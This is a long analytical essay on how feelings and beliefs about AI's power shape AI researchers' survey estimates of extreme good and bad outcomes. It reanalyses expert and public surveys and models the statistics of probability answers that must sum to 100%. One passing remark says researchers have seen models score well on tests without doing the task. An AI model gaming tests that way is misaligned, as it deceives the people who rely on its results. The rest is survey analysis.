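Judgments of risk can also depend more on remembered cases than on feelings. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, showed 33 students in Basel pairs of cancers and asked which killed more people in Switzerland each year. They also asked how many deaths from each cancer the students could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, and how much dread each cancer inspired. The recalled deaths predicted 74% of the choices, while dread predicted 54%, barely better than chance. Dread did about as well as recall when the students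 had to say how much public money should be spent to prevent a single death, predicting 62% of the choices compared with 60% for recall.

So people seem to rely less on feeling when they estimate how often something happens than when they decide how much it matters. The five-outcome question asks for a probability, which resembles the first kind of judgment. But the Basel students could count friends and relatives, whereas researchers have no remembered cases of human extinction to count. *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, a later account of the theory, extends it to judgments of probability and suggests that people fall back on feeling especially when a judgment is complex. Few judgments are more complex than estimating the long-run effect of machines that don't yet exist. These experiments don't show how much feeling would influence such an estimate, but there is little reason to assume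 that the influence would be small.

### What this means for AI researchers

The theory makes three testable predictions about researchers. Those who feel warmly about AI should expect more benefit and less harm from it than their colleagues do. Reading only about AI's dangers should lead a researcher to expect less benefit, and reading only about its promise should lead them to expect less harm. The inverse link between expected benefit and expected harm should also be stronger when people answer quickly. A busy researcher who reaches the five-outcome question in the middle of a long survey may answer more like the hurried Australian students than the unhurried ones.

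The failed condition in the replication limits the second prediction. If researchers respond as the British and American participants did, evidence that AI will be less useful than they expected should lower their hopes without making them more afraid.

The first prediction is easy to overstate, because many people can still expect both large benefits and large risks when the inverse link is as strong as psychologists find across people. Suppose researchers rated the benefits and the risks of AI separately, as academic experts did for 71 possible developments in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). If the two sets of ratings follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share of people with above-median benefit ratings who also rate the risks above the median is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle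 is in radians. With no correlation, the share is 50%. It is 46% at −0.12, the average for the unhurried students, and 38% at −0.37, the figure for the hurried students. Even at −0.75 it would be 23%.

So if the affect heuristic worked on researchers exactly as it did on the hurried students, more than a third of the more hopeful half would still be more worried than the typical researcher. The theory describes how people's judgments compare with one another's and how they shift, but not how high those judgments are. Everyone in a field could therefore have high hopes and serious fears, even if the more hopeful members tended to worry less.

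The theory also has a gap that matters for AI. When Finucane and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out how people combine the good and bad feelings in the pool. They mention a rapid "affective algebra" whose rules "remain to be discovered". This hardly matters for food preservatives, since few people have strong feelings about them in both directions. An AI researcher may have strong feelings in both directions about AI. She may picture a cure for the disease that killed her father, and also a system that nobody can switch off. If the two feelings blend into one mild impression, she will give moderate answers about both benefit and risk. If the question about flourishing calls up the first picture and the question about extinction calls up the second, her feelings will raise both answers.

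## What answers that must add to 100% can show

The survey's 64% measures how often the same person gives some probability to both extremes. The affect heuristic instead predicts that hope and fear are negatively correlated, so researchers who are more hopeful than their colleagues should also be less afraid.

If researchers' probabilities for "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes are positively correlated, some researchers must have given weight to both. To find the sign of the correlation, an analyst can multiply each researcher's two probabilities and average the products over everyone. The correlation is positive if this average is higher than the product of the two group averages, and negative if it is lower. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives group averages of 23% and 9%, whose product is 0.0207. If nobody had given weight to both extremes, every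 researcher's product would be zero and the correlation would have to be negative. However, the correlation can also be negative when some researchers do give weight to both.

So the 64% rules out only the starkest inverse link, in which one camp of researchers sees a chance of flourishing and none of extinction, and another sees the reverse. Some researchers come close to that pattern. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes, which *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests may reflect overconfidence. A researcher who gives a high probability to the best outcome and zero to the worst lowers the correlation. One who gives zero to both extremes, perhaps because she thinks HLMI will change little, raises it, since she is below average on both. The 36% who gave zero to at least one extreme in 2023 include both kinds of researcher, and the published figures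 don't separate them.

### The gap between optimists and everyone else

The gap between net optimists and other respondents comes closer to showing a correlation. In the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues, 48% of the net optimists gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, compared with about 78% of everyone else. This inverse tendency is in the direction the affect heuristic predicts.

But part of the gap comes from the definition of a net optimist. The chart of 800 individual answers has a similar problem. It ranks people by overall optimism, so the fearful answers would gather at one end whatever the relationship between hope and fear.

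A simple model shows how large a gap the arithmetic alone can produce. Suppose researchers had no views about AI and divided their 100% at random, with every possible division equally likely. The share giving at least *x* to "extremely bad" would be (1 − *x*)⁴ overall and (1 − 2*x*)³ among net optimists. Random answers average 20% for each option, more than twice what researchers gave "extremely bad", so too many random answers would reach a 5% threshold. With a 13% threshold, 57% of random answers reach it, close to the 58% of researchers who gave 5% or more.

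| | Net optimists | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023, at least 5% on "extremely bad" | 48% | 78% | 30 points |
| Random answers, at least 13% on "extremely bad" | 41% | 74% | 33 points |

People with no feelings about AI who answered at random would produce a gap about as large as the real one. The comparison is rough, since random answers would make half of them net optimists, while researchers leaned towards good outcomes. Even so, the 78% is poor evidence that liking AI makes researchers fear it less.

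An appendix table by Grace and colleagues seems to show a far stronger inverse pattern, but it conflicts with the next table. It compares respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with those who had thought about them little. Of those who had thought a lot, 71% gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, and only 41% gave "extremely good" outcomes that much. For those who had thought little, the figures were 34% and 68%. The next table gives a median of 5% for "extremely bad" in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. The figures for "extremely good" are also inconsistent with the medians. Unless the two tables define the groups differently, one of them contains a mistake, so the pattern can't count as evidence.

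Other comparisons between groups point the opposite way, if anything. Women expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, which on its own would make hope and fear rise together. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave "extremely good" a median of 15%, compared with 10% for those who took theirs in North America. Both groups gave "extremely bad" a median of 5%, but on the separate questions about extinction or disempowerment the median was higher for the group educated in Asia, at 10% compared with 5%. However, the pattern within each group can be the opposite of the pattern between groups, and medians that fall on round numbers are a coarse measure.

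### Why shares of a total tend to move apart

Answers that must add to 100% tend to correlate negatively with one another whatever people believe, so the difficulty is not limited to the definition of a net optimist.

With only two options, the correlation is exactly −1, because each point added to one comes off the other. With more options, the loss is spread among them. Suppose there are *n* options that are interchangeable, so that answers to each vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, *r*. The total is always 100%, so it doesn't vary at all. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them, and here that must come to zero. If each option has variance *v*, there are *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*:

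*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv* = 0, so *r* = −1/(*n* − 1)

For five options, the correlation is −0.25. Nothing about feelings or AI went into that figure.

The five outcomes in the survey are not interchangeable, since researchers gave "on balance good" three times as much on average as "extremely bad". The usual model for unequal shares is the Dirichlet distribution. It describes what happens if each person gives every outcome a raw score, with no connection between the scores, then scales all five so that they add to 100%. (The scores must come from a standard family called gamma distributions.) If two outcomes have mean shares m₁ and m₂, the correlation between them is:

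*r* = −√( m₁m₂ / ((1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)) )

The formula gives −0.25 again when all five means are 20%. For the two extremes in 2023, whose means were 23% and 9%, it gives −√(0.0207 / (0.77 × 0.91)), or about −0.17. The next table applies it to other pairs as well, using the 2023 means and the 2022 means from AI Impacts.

| Correlation of "extremely good" with | 2023 means | 2022 means |
|---|---|---|
| "On balance good" | −0.35 | −0.33 |
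| "More or less neutral" | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| "On balance bad" | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| "Extremely bad" | −0.17 | −0.23 |

These are the correlations to expect when people's hopes and fears are unrelated. The survey would show the inverse link only if the real correlation between the extremes were below this baseline, not just below zero. The baseline rose from −0.23 in 2022 to −0.17 in 2023 because the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%. Anyone who compared the raw correlations for the two years might conclude that hope and fear had become less opposed, when researchers had only assigned less probability to the worst outcome.

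The baseline arises because each researcher's answers must add to 100%. A researcher who gives "extremely good" 23% has 77% left for the other four outcomes, and on average 9 points of that go to "extremely bad". A more hopeful colleague who gives "extremely good" 43% has only 57% left, and if she divides it in the same proportions, she gives "extremely bad" 6.7%. She looks less afraid, but the two agree on how likely the other four outcomes are relative to one another.

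The formula is a guide, because real answers don't follow a Dirichlet distribution. The median for "extremely good" was 10% and the mean 23%, so a minority gave it very high probabilities. A Dirichlet model that matched both figures would have a median of about 0.2% for "extremely bad", but the actual median was 5%. The formula also assumes that answers for "extremely good" vary about one and a half times as much as answers for "extremely bad". If they varied twice as much instead, and researchers who gave "extremely good" higher probabilities lowered their other answers proportionally, the baseline would be −0.23. So a correlation of about −0.2 in the survey data would be very weak evidence about whether researchers' hopes reduce their fears.

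### Ratings and probabilities

The psychologists who found the inverse link didn't face this problem, because they asked for separate ratings. If two such ratings are unrelated, their correlation is about zero, or even positive if some people give everything high ratings, as may have happened among the Swedes who least enjoyed thinking hard.

The same correlation therefore means different things in the two kinds of study. The average of −0.12 among the unhurried students was a weak inverse link. In the five-outcome question, −0.12 would be above the baseline and suggest that hopeful researchers were slightly more worried than the fixed total alone would imply. The hurried students' −0.37 would count as an inverse link in either study, but a much less impressive one in the survey, where the fixed total could account for roughly half of it.

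A rating of how risky a technology is can combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be. In the survey, the severity of the outcome is fixed, and respondents estimate only how likely it is. They also judge only the overall effect of HLMI, so a researcher who expects a mix of large benefits and large harms might rate both as high on separate scales but assign almost no probability to either extreme in the survey.

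So even a clear result from the survey would test the affect heuristic only indirectly. The survey can test a narrower claim, that researchers who think flourishing is more likely also think catastrophe is less likely, by more than the 100% rule requires. Surveys that ask AI experts to rate risk and benefit separately come closer to what the psychologists did.

### The correlation that nobody seems to have published

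Grace and colleagues put the anonymised answers and the full list of questions on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research data. Anyone could use them to check the correlation between the two extremes, but no published analysis appears to report it.

Adamczewski's (2024) detailed reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, doesn't give the correlation. It covers only how to combine researchers' estimates of when machines will be able to do all human tasks or jobs, and a footnote explains that it ignores the question about whether AI's overall impact will be good or bad. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which announced the work, invites others to use its open-source code for their own analyses. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results doesn't give the correlation either.

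The first step would be to correlate the two answers across all 2,704 people, using both the probabilities and their ranks, because a few people who gave 90% to one extreme could have a large effect on the correlation between the probabilities. Chance would typically shift the result by only about 0.02 (one divided by the square root of 2,704), which is small enough to tell −0.17 from −0.25. The baseline is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than the sample size.

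A better test would avoid the baseline by calculating, for each researcher, what fraction of the probability not given to "extremely good" went to "extremely bad". In the Dirichlet model, this fraction is independent of the probability given to "extremely good", so the correlation between them would be zero. The table shows this calculation for four invented researchers.

| Researcher | "Extremely good" | "Extremely bad" | Fraction of the remainder on "extremely bad" |
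|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 15% | 37.5% |

Researcher 2 is three times as hopeful as researcher 1 and half as afraid, but the fixed total explains this apparent inverse link entirely, because both give "extremely bad" the same fraction of what remains after "extremely good" is taken out. Compared with researcher 1, researcher 3 shows a real inverse link and researcher 4 shows the opposite. The analyst should also run the test taking out "extremely bad" first, because real answers may fit the model in only one direction.

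This method works even when people answer zero. The fraction of the remainder is undefined only for people who gave "extremely good" 100%. Comparing each extreme with the neutral option by taking logarithms of the ratios would fail for the 36% of respondents who gave zero to at least one extreme, because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. Adamczewski had a similar problem when combining estimates of timing. One way of averaging, based on odds, didn't work because many answers were 0% or 100%, and replacing them with less extreme numbers was a subjective choice that greatly changed the results.

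The separate extinction questions offer another check. According to AI Impacts, 97% and 95% of respondents answered some version of the two kinds of question that mention extinction, so nearly everyone gave both a probability for "extremely good" and a separate probability for extinction or disempowerment. The form didn't require these two answers to fit into the same 100%, but respondents who tried to be consistent would still have kept them compatible, so this check wouldn't remove the baseline entirely. The analyst would also have to analyze the three wordings separately.

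A correlation well below the baseline would mean that the inverse link holds among AI researchers, even though most of them give weight to both extremes. It wouldn't show that feelings caused the link, since a calm overall judgment could have the same effect. Because the fixed total pushes the two answers apart, a correlation close to zero would mean that something else was pushing them together, such as differences in how powerful researchers expect AI to be.

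## Whether expertise weakens the inverse link

If people rely on a general feeling because they know too little to judge risk and benefit separately, experts should show a weaker inverse link than the public does. AI is a good test case because researchers have asked AI experts to rate its risks and benefits on separate scales, so a higher rating on one does not require a lower rating on the other.

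### AI experts and the German public

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Some are close to present fact, such as AI driving cars, and others are speculative, such as AI destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it happened. Brauner and colleagues call the last rating, an overall verdict, "value". They converted all answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

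A survey company recruited the public sample, 1,100 people after exclusions, to resemble the German population. The 119 experts came from about 450 academic researchers whom the team contacted through their own networks and lists of recent authors and speakers. Most worked in Germany. Their median experience with AI was five years, and only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge". The expert group is better described as people who work on AI than as leading figures in the field.

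| | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | +19 | +35 |
| Average benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Average value | −4 | −20 |
| Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Correlation of risk with value | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| Correlation of benefit with value | +0.71 | +0.87 |
| Effect on value of 10 more points of risk | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Effect on value of 10 more points of benefit | +6.2 | +7.0 |

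The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Both groups showed the inverse link, but it was about half as strong among the experts. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval is −0.45 to −0.12 for the experts and −0.67 to −0.60 for the public. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, about 40% of the experts with above-median hopes also had above-median fears, compared with 28% of members of the public with above-median hopes.

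These correlations are across people, because Brauner and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings before correlating them. The confidence intervals have the width expected from 119 and 1,100 people, although the table's caption mentions the 71 topics, which could suggest a correlation across statements. The right comparison is therefore with the averages of −0.12 and −0.37 for the Australian students. That comparison is still loose, because averaging over 15 statements cancels some of the noise in single answers and so tends to give a stronger correlation than one item would.

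The last two rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates how much value changes with one rating when the other stays the same. Experts who rated AI 10 points riskier than their colleagues did, but equally useful, valued it only 2 points lower on average. Among the public, the difference was 3.6 points. Benefit counted for about three times as much as risk among the experts and about twice as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI leads experts to give its risks less weight.

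The table can also be used to test whether one overall evaluation drives both ratings. If it does, the correlation between risk and benefit should match the product of their correlations with value. For the experts, the product is −0.42 × 0.71, or −0.30, which is the correlation that Brauner and colleagues found. For the public, the product is −0.65, and they found −0.64. If people had instead judged risk and benefit separately and then added them up to reach an overall judgment, such a close match in both groups would be a coincidence.

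So the experts' ratings seem to come from the same process, with the overall evaluation influencing the risk rating much less. The match doesn't show whether this evaluation is a feeling or a considered opinion.

The weaker link among experts also doesn't show that knowledge made the difference. If most experts like AI, their feelings about it vary less, and feelings that hardly vary can't produce a strong correlation, even if everyone relies on them completely. Comparing the regression weights with the correlations gives this explanation some support. The experts' value ratings varied about 15% less than their risk ratings, while the public's value ratings varied about 10% more than their risk ratings. The experts were also younger than the public, nearly four in five were men, and they answered in English while the public answered in German.

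Extra deliberation is a less likely explanation. The typical expert finished the survey in nine and a half minutes, which left less than eight seconds for each rating. There were 15 statements with five ratings each, including one for risk to society that the team dropped because it tracked personal risk so closely. Brauner and colleagues, whose study was published as *Charting the AI perception gap* (AI & Society, 2026), acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions more than careful weighing.

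The ratings also measure something different from the hopes and fears in the five-outcome question. Experts gave "AI destroys humanity" a risk of +31, well below "AI knows everything about me" at +74. They can't have thought losing their privacy would be worse than extinction. They rated extinction as very unlikely, at −76, which presumably lowered its risk rating. Each statement had only about 25 expert ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. A weaker inverse link across a mix of statements about privacy, jobs and driverless cars is only indirect evidence about experts' views on flourishing and extinction.

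### High risk and high benefit together

A larger survey had different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Bao and colleagues, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, and compared the results with a survey of the public.

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk, high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
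| Positive (low risk, high benefit) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risk, low benefit) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low risk, low benefit) | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |

Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risk and high benefit, and those who saw both were the largest group of scientists. This is the closest parallel in separate ratings to the 64% who gave weight to both extremes. On these figures, though, the inverse link was stronger among scientists than among the public, which is the reverse of what Brauner and colleagues found. Two-thirds of the scientists who saw high benefits also saw high risks, compared with nearly all of the few who saw low benefits. In the public, the corresponding shares were 83% and 89%.

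The calculation is rough because it leaves out the ambiguous type, which covers nearly half of the public, and because "high" may not mean quite the same thing in the two surveys. It still shows that the share of people who see both high benefits and high risks can be large for a reason unrelated to the inverse link. Far more scientists than laypeople see high benefits, so more of them could also see high risks.

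O'Donovan and colleagues also ran their own survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 complete answers, about 4% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who began the survey. They offered no payment, so people with something to say about AI and society were probably more likely to reply, as the team acknowledges. The results may therefore not represent the other 96%.

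The same team first published the results in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

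Researchers and the public differed much less about harm. When researchers chose possible negative effects from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, the same as the public's. This overlap may be evidence that researchers' greater enthusiasm had not simply lowered their sense of danger. But the list records which harms people recognise, not how serious they think those harms are, so researchers could still take them more lightly than the public does.

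The question about balance can't settle the matter either, because it combines judgments of benefit and harm into one answer. A researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases and also fears it will end democracy might answer "roughly equal", and so might one who expects AI to have little effect either way. *Visions, values, voices* does report that the researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, which is one sign that the optimists were not complacent.

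O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from how people use it, and offers the result as a corrective to the focus on existential risk.

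The result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, though. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see spreading. Asking for a single worry also makes people less likely to mention improbable disasters, however bad they would be. O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that the 2023 survey treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape what AI does.

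### Language researchers on revolution and catastrophe

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, whether they agreed with a series of blunt statements. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Of the 480 people who completed it, the paper reports on the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that standard. The answer scale ran from "agree" to "disagree" with no neutral option, but people could decline to take a side.

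Of the respondents who took a side, 73% agreed that automation by AI could plausibly bring changes to society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents said they would have agreed with the second statement if its comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think that 36% understates serious concern.

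Michael and colleagues didn't report what share of people agreed with both statements, but their published figures imply that it was at most 36%. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 26%. They found that all the opinions in that part of the survey were positively correlated, so the overlap was probably between those figures. In that case, at least seven in ten of the people who thought a catastrophe plausible also expected a revolution.

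That positive correlation isn't evidence against the inverse link, because the Industrial Revolution statement is only about how large the changes could be, and people who dread them can agree with it as readily as people who look forward to them. On the survey's question about benefit, 87% said NLP research would have a positive net effect on the world in future. Only 32% of them thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect a positive effect, so here the link was inverse. These percentages correspond to a correlation of about −0.20, which is weak and not far from the −0.30 among Brauner and colleagues' experts.

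Michael and colleagues did report the overlap for this pair, finding that 23% of respondents expected NLP to do good on balance and also thought an AI catastrophe plausible. The other percentages imply about 28%, so the 23% is probably a share of all respondents, including those who declined to take a side. Michael and colleagues suggest that these researchers may think the potential benefits are great enough to outweigh a threat to civilisation. A simpler reading is that "plausible" can mean a small chance of disaster, which is compatible with expecting a good result.

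The inverse link in this survey can also be explained without feelings. "Net" impact already subtracts the harm, so anyone who takes a catastrophe seriously has good reason to be less confident that the net impact will be positive. There is some evidence of a general mood as well. Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that tended to go together and found a group they labelled "deep learning pessimism". People who scored high on it thought that much research in the field was on the wrong track or of dubious value, that catastrophe was plausible, and that NLP would not do good in future. A low opinion of a field's scientific standards has little to do with the chance of nuclear-scale disaster, so a general negative mood may connect them. But this pattern explained only 5.2% of the variation in the answers.

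### Toxicologists and biotechnology experts

Experts on other hazards show the inverse link too. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic and colleagues describe a survey of members of the British Toxicological Society. The members' judgments of risk and benefit were inversely related, and more strongly so for items they had stronger feelings about.

They then asked the toxicologists to quickly rate 30 chemical items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, from bad to good. Next, the toxicologists judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, defined as less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would start to be concerned. At that level the risk from every item should be tiny, so it should have little to do with how good or bad the item seems. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists judged the "bad" chemicals riskier than the "good" ones, and the median correlation between the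 two ratings was −0.50. Those with the strongest inverse link between risk and benefit in the earlier survey also tended to rely most on their feelings here.

This is strong evidence that training doesn't remove the influence of feeling, because dose is the central idea of toxicology. It is weaker evidence of how large that influence is. The chemicals that toxicologists call bad are often the more poisonous ones, and some toxicologists may doubt that any exposure to a carcinogen is entirely safe, so part of the correlation could reflect professional caution. The correlations were also calculated across chemicals for each toxicologist, so they can't be compared with the figures for AI experts. Because no lay group did the same task, the survey can't show whether expertise weakened the influence.

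A 2004 study of biotechnology by Savadori and colleagues compared experts with laypeople. The experts saw applications in food and medicine as less harmful and more useful than the public did, and AI experts differ from the public about AI in the same way. For food applications, perceived benefits helped to predict both groups' estimates of risk. For medical applications, perceived benefits helped to predict the experts' estimates, while the only useful predictor for laypeople was how much harm they expected. If knowledge reliably separated judgments of risk from judgments of benefit, perceived benefits should have helped to predict laypeople's estimates of medical risk but not the experts'.

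### What else comes with expertise

Experts differ from the public in what they expect to gain from AI as well as in what they know about it. In 2024 surveys by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 76% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among American adults in general, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. Many of the experts may be right, since Pew drew them from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, whose careers tend to benefit when the field does well. But expecting to benefit personally may also make them more optimistic about AI's effects on society.

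An interest that all experts share would raise their average hopes and lower their average fears compared with the public's. It wouldn't by itself create an inverse link among the experts, because a correlation depends on how people differ. Differences in attitude within the profession matter more for that, and they can be large. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared AI safety researchers with academics and engineers who also know AI professionally. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the other two groups both averaged above 3. Safety researchers have spent longer on the arguments for catastrophe, but many chose their speciality because those arguments already worried them, so the comparison can't separate what they learned from what they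 felt beforehand.

Similar differences appear among people who do the same kind of work. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 46% of women and 53% of respondents from underrepresented minorities thought an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups have less faith in society's ability to manage dangerous technology because they have already suffered more than their share of its harms. Such experience is a kind of knowledge that a computer science degree does not provide.

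Research on other technologies suggests the same. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Siegrist and colleagues that compared how 375 laypeople and 46 experts viewed nanotechnology and found that the gap in perceived risk reflected values as well as knowledge. They also cite Sjöberg's work on nuclear waste, which found that attitudes and moral values shaped perceived risk more than knowledge did. A weaker inverse link among experts could therefore come from greater knowledge, more similar attitudes, or both, and these surveys cannot show how much each contributes.

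### Familiar and unfamiliar assets

A study of investments comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge, because it compares people's judgments of familiar and unfamiliar assets. Yoav Ganzach's *Judging Risk and Return of Financial Assets* (2000) reported that judged risk and judged return rose together for familiar assets but moved in opposite directions for unfamiliar ones. With unfamiliar assets, it was as if people had first decided whether an asset was good and then credited the good ones with high returns and low risk.

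In finance, these judgments can be checked against a right answer. Investors usually won't hold a risky asset unless they expect it to pay more than a safe one, so risk and expected return tend to rise together. People judged this relationship correctly when they could draw on what they knew about an asset, but reversed it when they had only an impression of the asset. That reversal is a much larger effect than the difference between AI experts and the German public, whose correlations were both negative.

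It is not obvious whether HLMI resembles a familiar or an unfamiliar asset. Researchers know today's AI systems well, including many of their failures. They have watched systems improve quickly, and some have seen models find ways to score well on a test without doing the task. A researcher who expects HLMI to be a more capable version of the systems she works on can use that experience to reason about what it might do and how it might go wrong.

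But the five-outcome question is about the long-run effect of HLMI, which nobody has seen. Investors who know an asset have a record of its past returns and losses, while researchers have no such record of HLMI's benefits or harms. Much of the answer also depends on politics and economics, where they have no special training. *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* (Sokolowska and Sleboda, 2015) distinguishes between how much a person knows about a hazard and how much scientists know about it. AI researchers know more than laypeople about AI, but there is little established science on HLMI's long-run effects.

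On that view, HLMI is closer to the unfamiliar asset, so the inverse link should persist when researchers think about HLMI, even if it weakens when they think about products they have used. Brauner and colleagues' public data could help test this. An analyst could separate statements about things AI already does from speculative ones, and check whether the experts' inverse link is stronger for the speculative ones. With only about 25 experts per statement, the analyst would have to pool many statements. The line between familiar and speculative has also moved since the survey.

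Researchers might judge an unfamiliar technology as investors judge familiar assets if they believe that more powerful technologies can do more good and more harm. This general rule is much like the one linking risk and return, and researchers can apply it to machines that don't yet exist. But the rule may have only a limited effect on their judgments. One of the first things people learn about investing is that higher returns carry higher risk, yet Ganzach still found the inverse link for unfamiliar assets.

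## How belief in AI's power raises both expectations

Researchers could expect both flourishing and catastrophe simply because they think AI will be extremely powerful, without having mixed feelings about it. Someone who expects HLMI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet did has little reason to predict either rapid growth in human flourishing or extinction. But someone who expects it to transform medicine and war has to take both possibilities seriously, since machines that could cure most diseases could probably also design new ones. Researchers who hoped for more would then also fear more, just as investors' judgments of risk and return rose together for familiar assets.

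### Two numbers for each researcher

A small model makes this explanation precise. It uses two numbers for each researcher. The total weight on extremes, *T*, is the probability she gives to an extreme outcome of either kind. The good share, *g*, is the fraction of *T* that she places on the extremely good outcome. So:

P(extremely good) = *T* · *g*

P(extremely bad) = *T* · (1 − *g*)

The remaining probability, 1 − *T*, goes to the three middle options. The table shows three invented researchers.

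| Researcher | *T* | *g* | "Extremely good" | "Extremely bad" | Middle options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% | 48% | 20% |

Ana and Ben both think an extremely good outcome is four times as likely as an extremely bad one. But Ana expects AI to change the world far more than Ben does, so she gives each outcome four times the probability that Ben gives it. Ana and Cleo agree on how much AI will change the world but disagree about whether the change will be good or bad, so the more hopeful of the two is less afraid. Ana gives an extremely good outcome twice the probability that Cleo does, and an extremely bad outcome a third of the probability that Cleo does.

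The affect heuristic would change *g*. If Cleo grows fonder of AI, her *g* rises, and every point she adds to "extremely good" is subtracted from "extremely bad". Belief in AI's power would change *T*. If Ben becomes convinced that HLMI will transform the world, both of his answers grow in proportion. Both influences can operate at once, even in one person. The correlation between hope and fear would be exactly −1 among researchers who differed only in *g* and +1 among those who differed only in *T*.

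### When hope and fear rise together

Real researchers presumably differ in both, so the sign of the correlation depends on which differences are larger. Suppose that *T* and *g* vary independently, so that knowing how much change a researcher expects gives no clue to whether she expects it to be good. The covariance between her two answers, which has the same sign as the correlation, is then:

var(*T*) · mean(*g*)(1 − mean(*g*)) − var(*g*) · (mean(*T*)² + var(*T*))

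The correlation is therefore positive only when:

var(*T*) / (mean(*T*)² + var(*T*)) > var(*g*) / (mean(*g*)(1 − mean(*g*)))

The left side measures how much researchers disagree about the size of the change, relative to the size they expect, and the right side measures how much they disagree about its direction. The right side is zero if everyone has the same *g*, and one if some researchers see only flourishing at the extremes and the rest see only catastrophe.

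Adding a fourth researcher, Dan, with a *T* of 0.2 and a *g* of 0.4, gives a positive case. He gives 8% to "extremely good" and 12% to "extremely bad". In a group with equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, *T* has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, and *g* has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. The left side is 0.09/0.34, or 0.26, and the right side is 0.04/0.24, or 0.17. The correlation between hope and fear is +0.22.

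The correlation becomes negative if the values of *T* stay the same but the group is more divided about direction, with a *g* of either 0.9 or 0.3. The mean of *g* is still 0.6, but its variance rises to 0.09 and the right side to 0.38, and the correlation falls to −0.17. The 100% rule alone would produce a correlation of about −0.33 for answers averaging 30% and 20%, so differences in *T* can raise the correlation a great deal without making it positive.

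The averages that Grace and colleagues published for 2023 imply a mean *T* of 32% and, if *T* and *g* are independent, a mean *g* of about 0.72. With those averages, if *T* and *g* had equal standard deviations, hope and fear would be positively correlated as long as the standard deviations were below about 0.32. So hope and fear could rise together without unusually strong disagreement about AI's power. But the published tables don't give either standard deviation.

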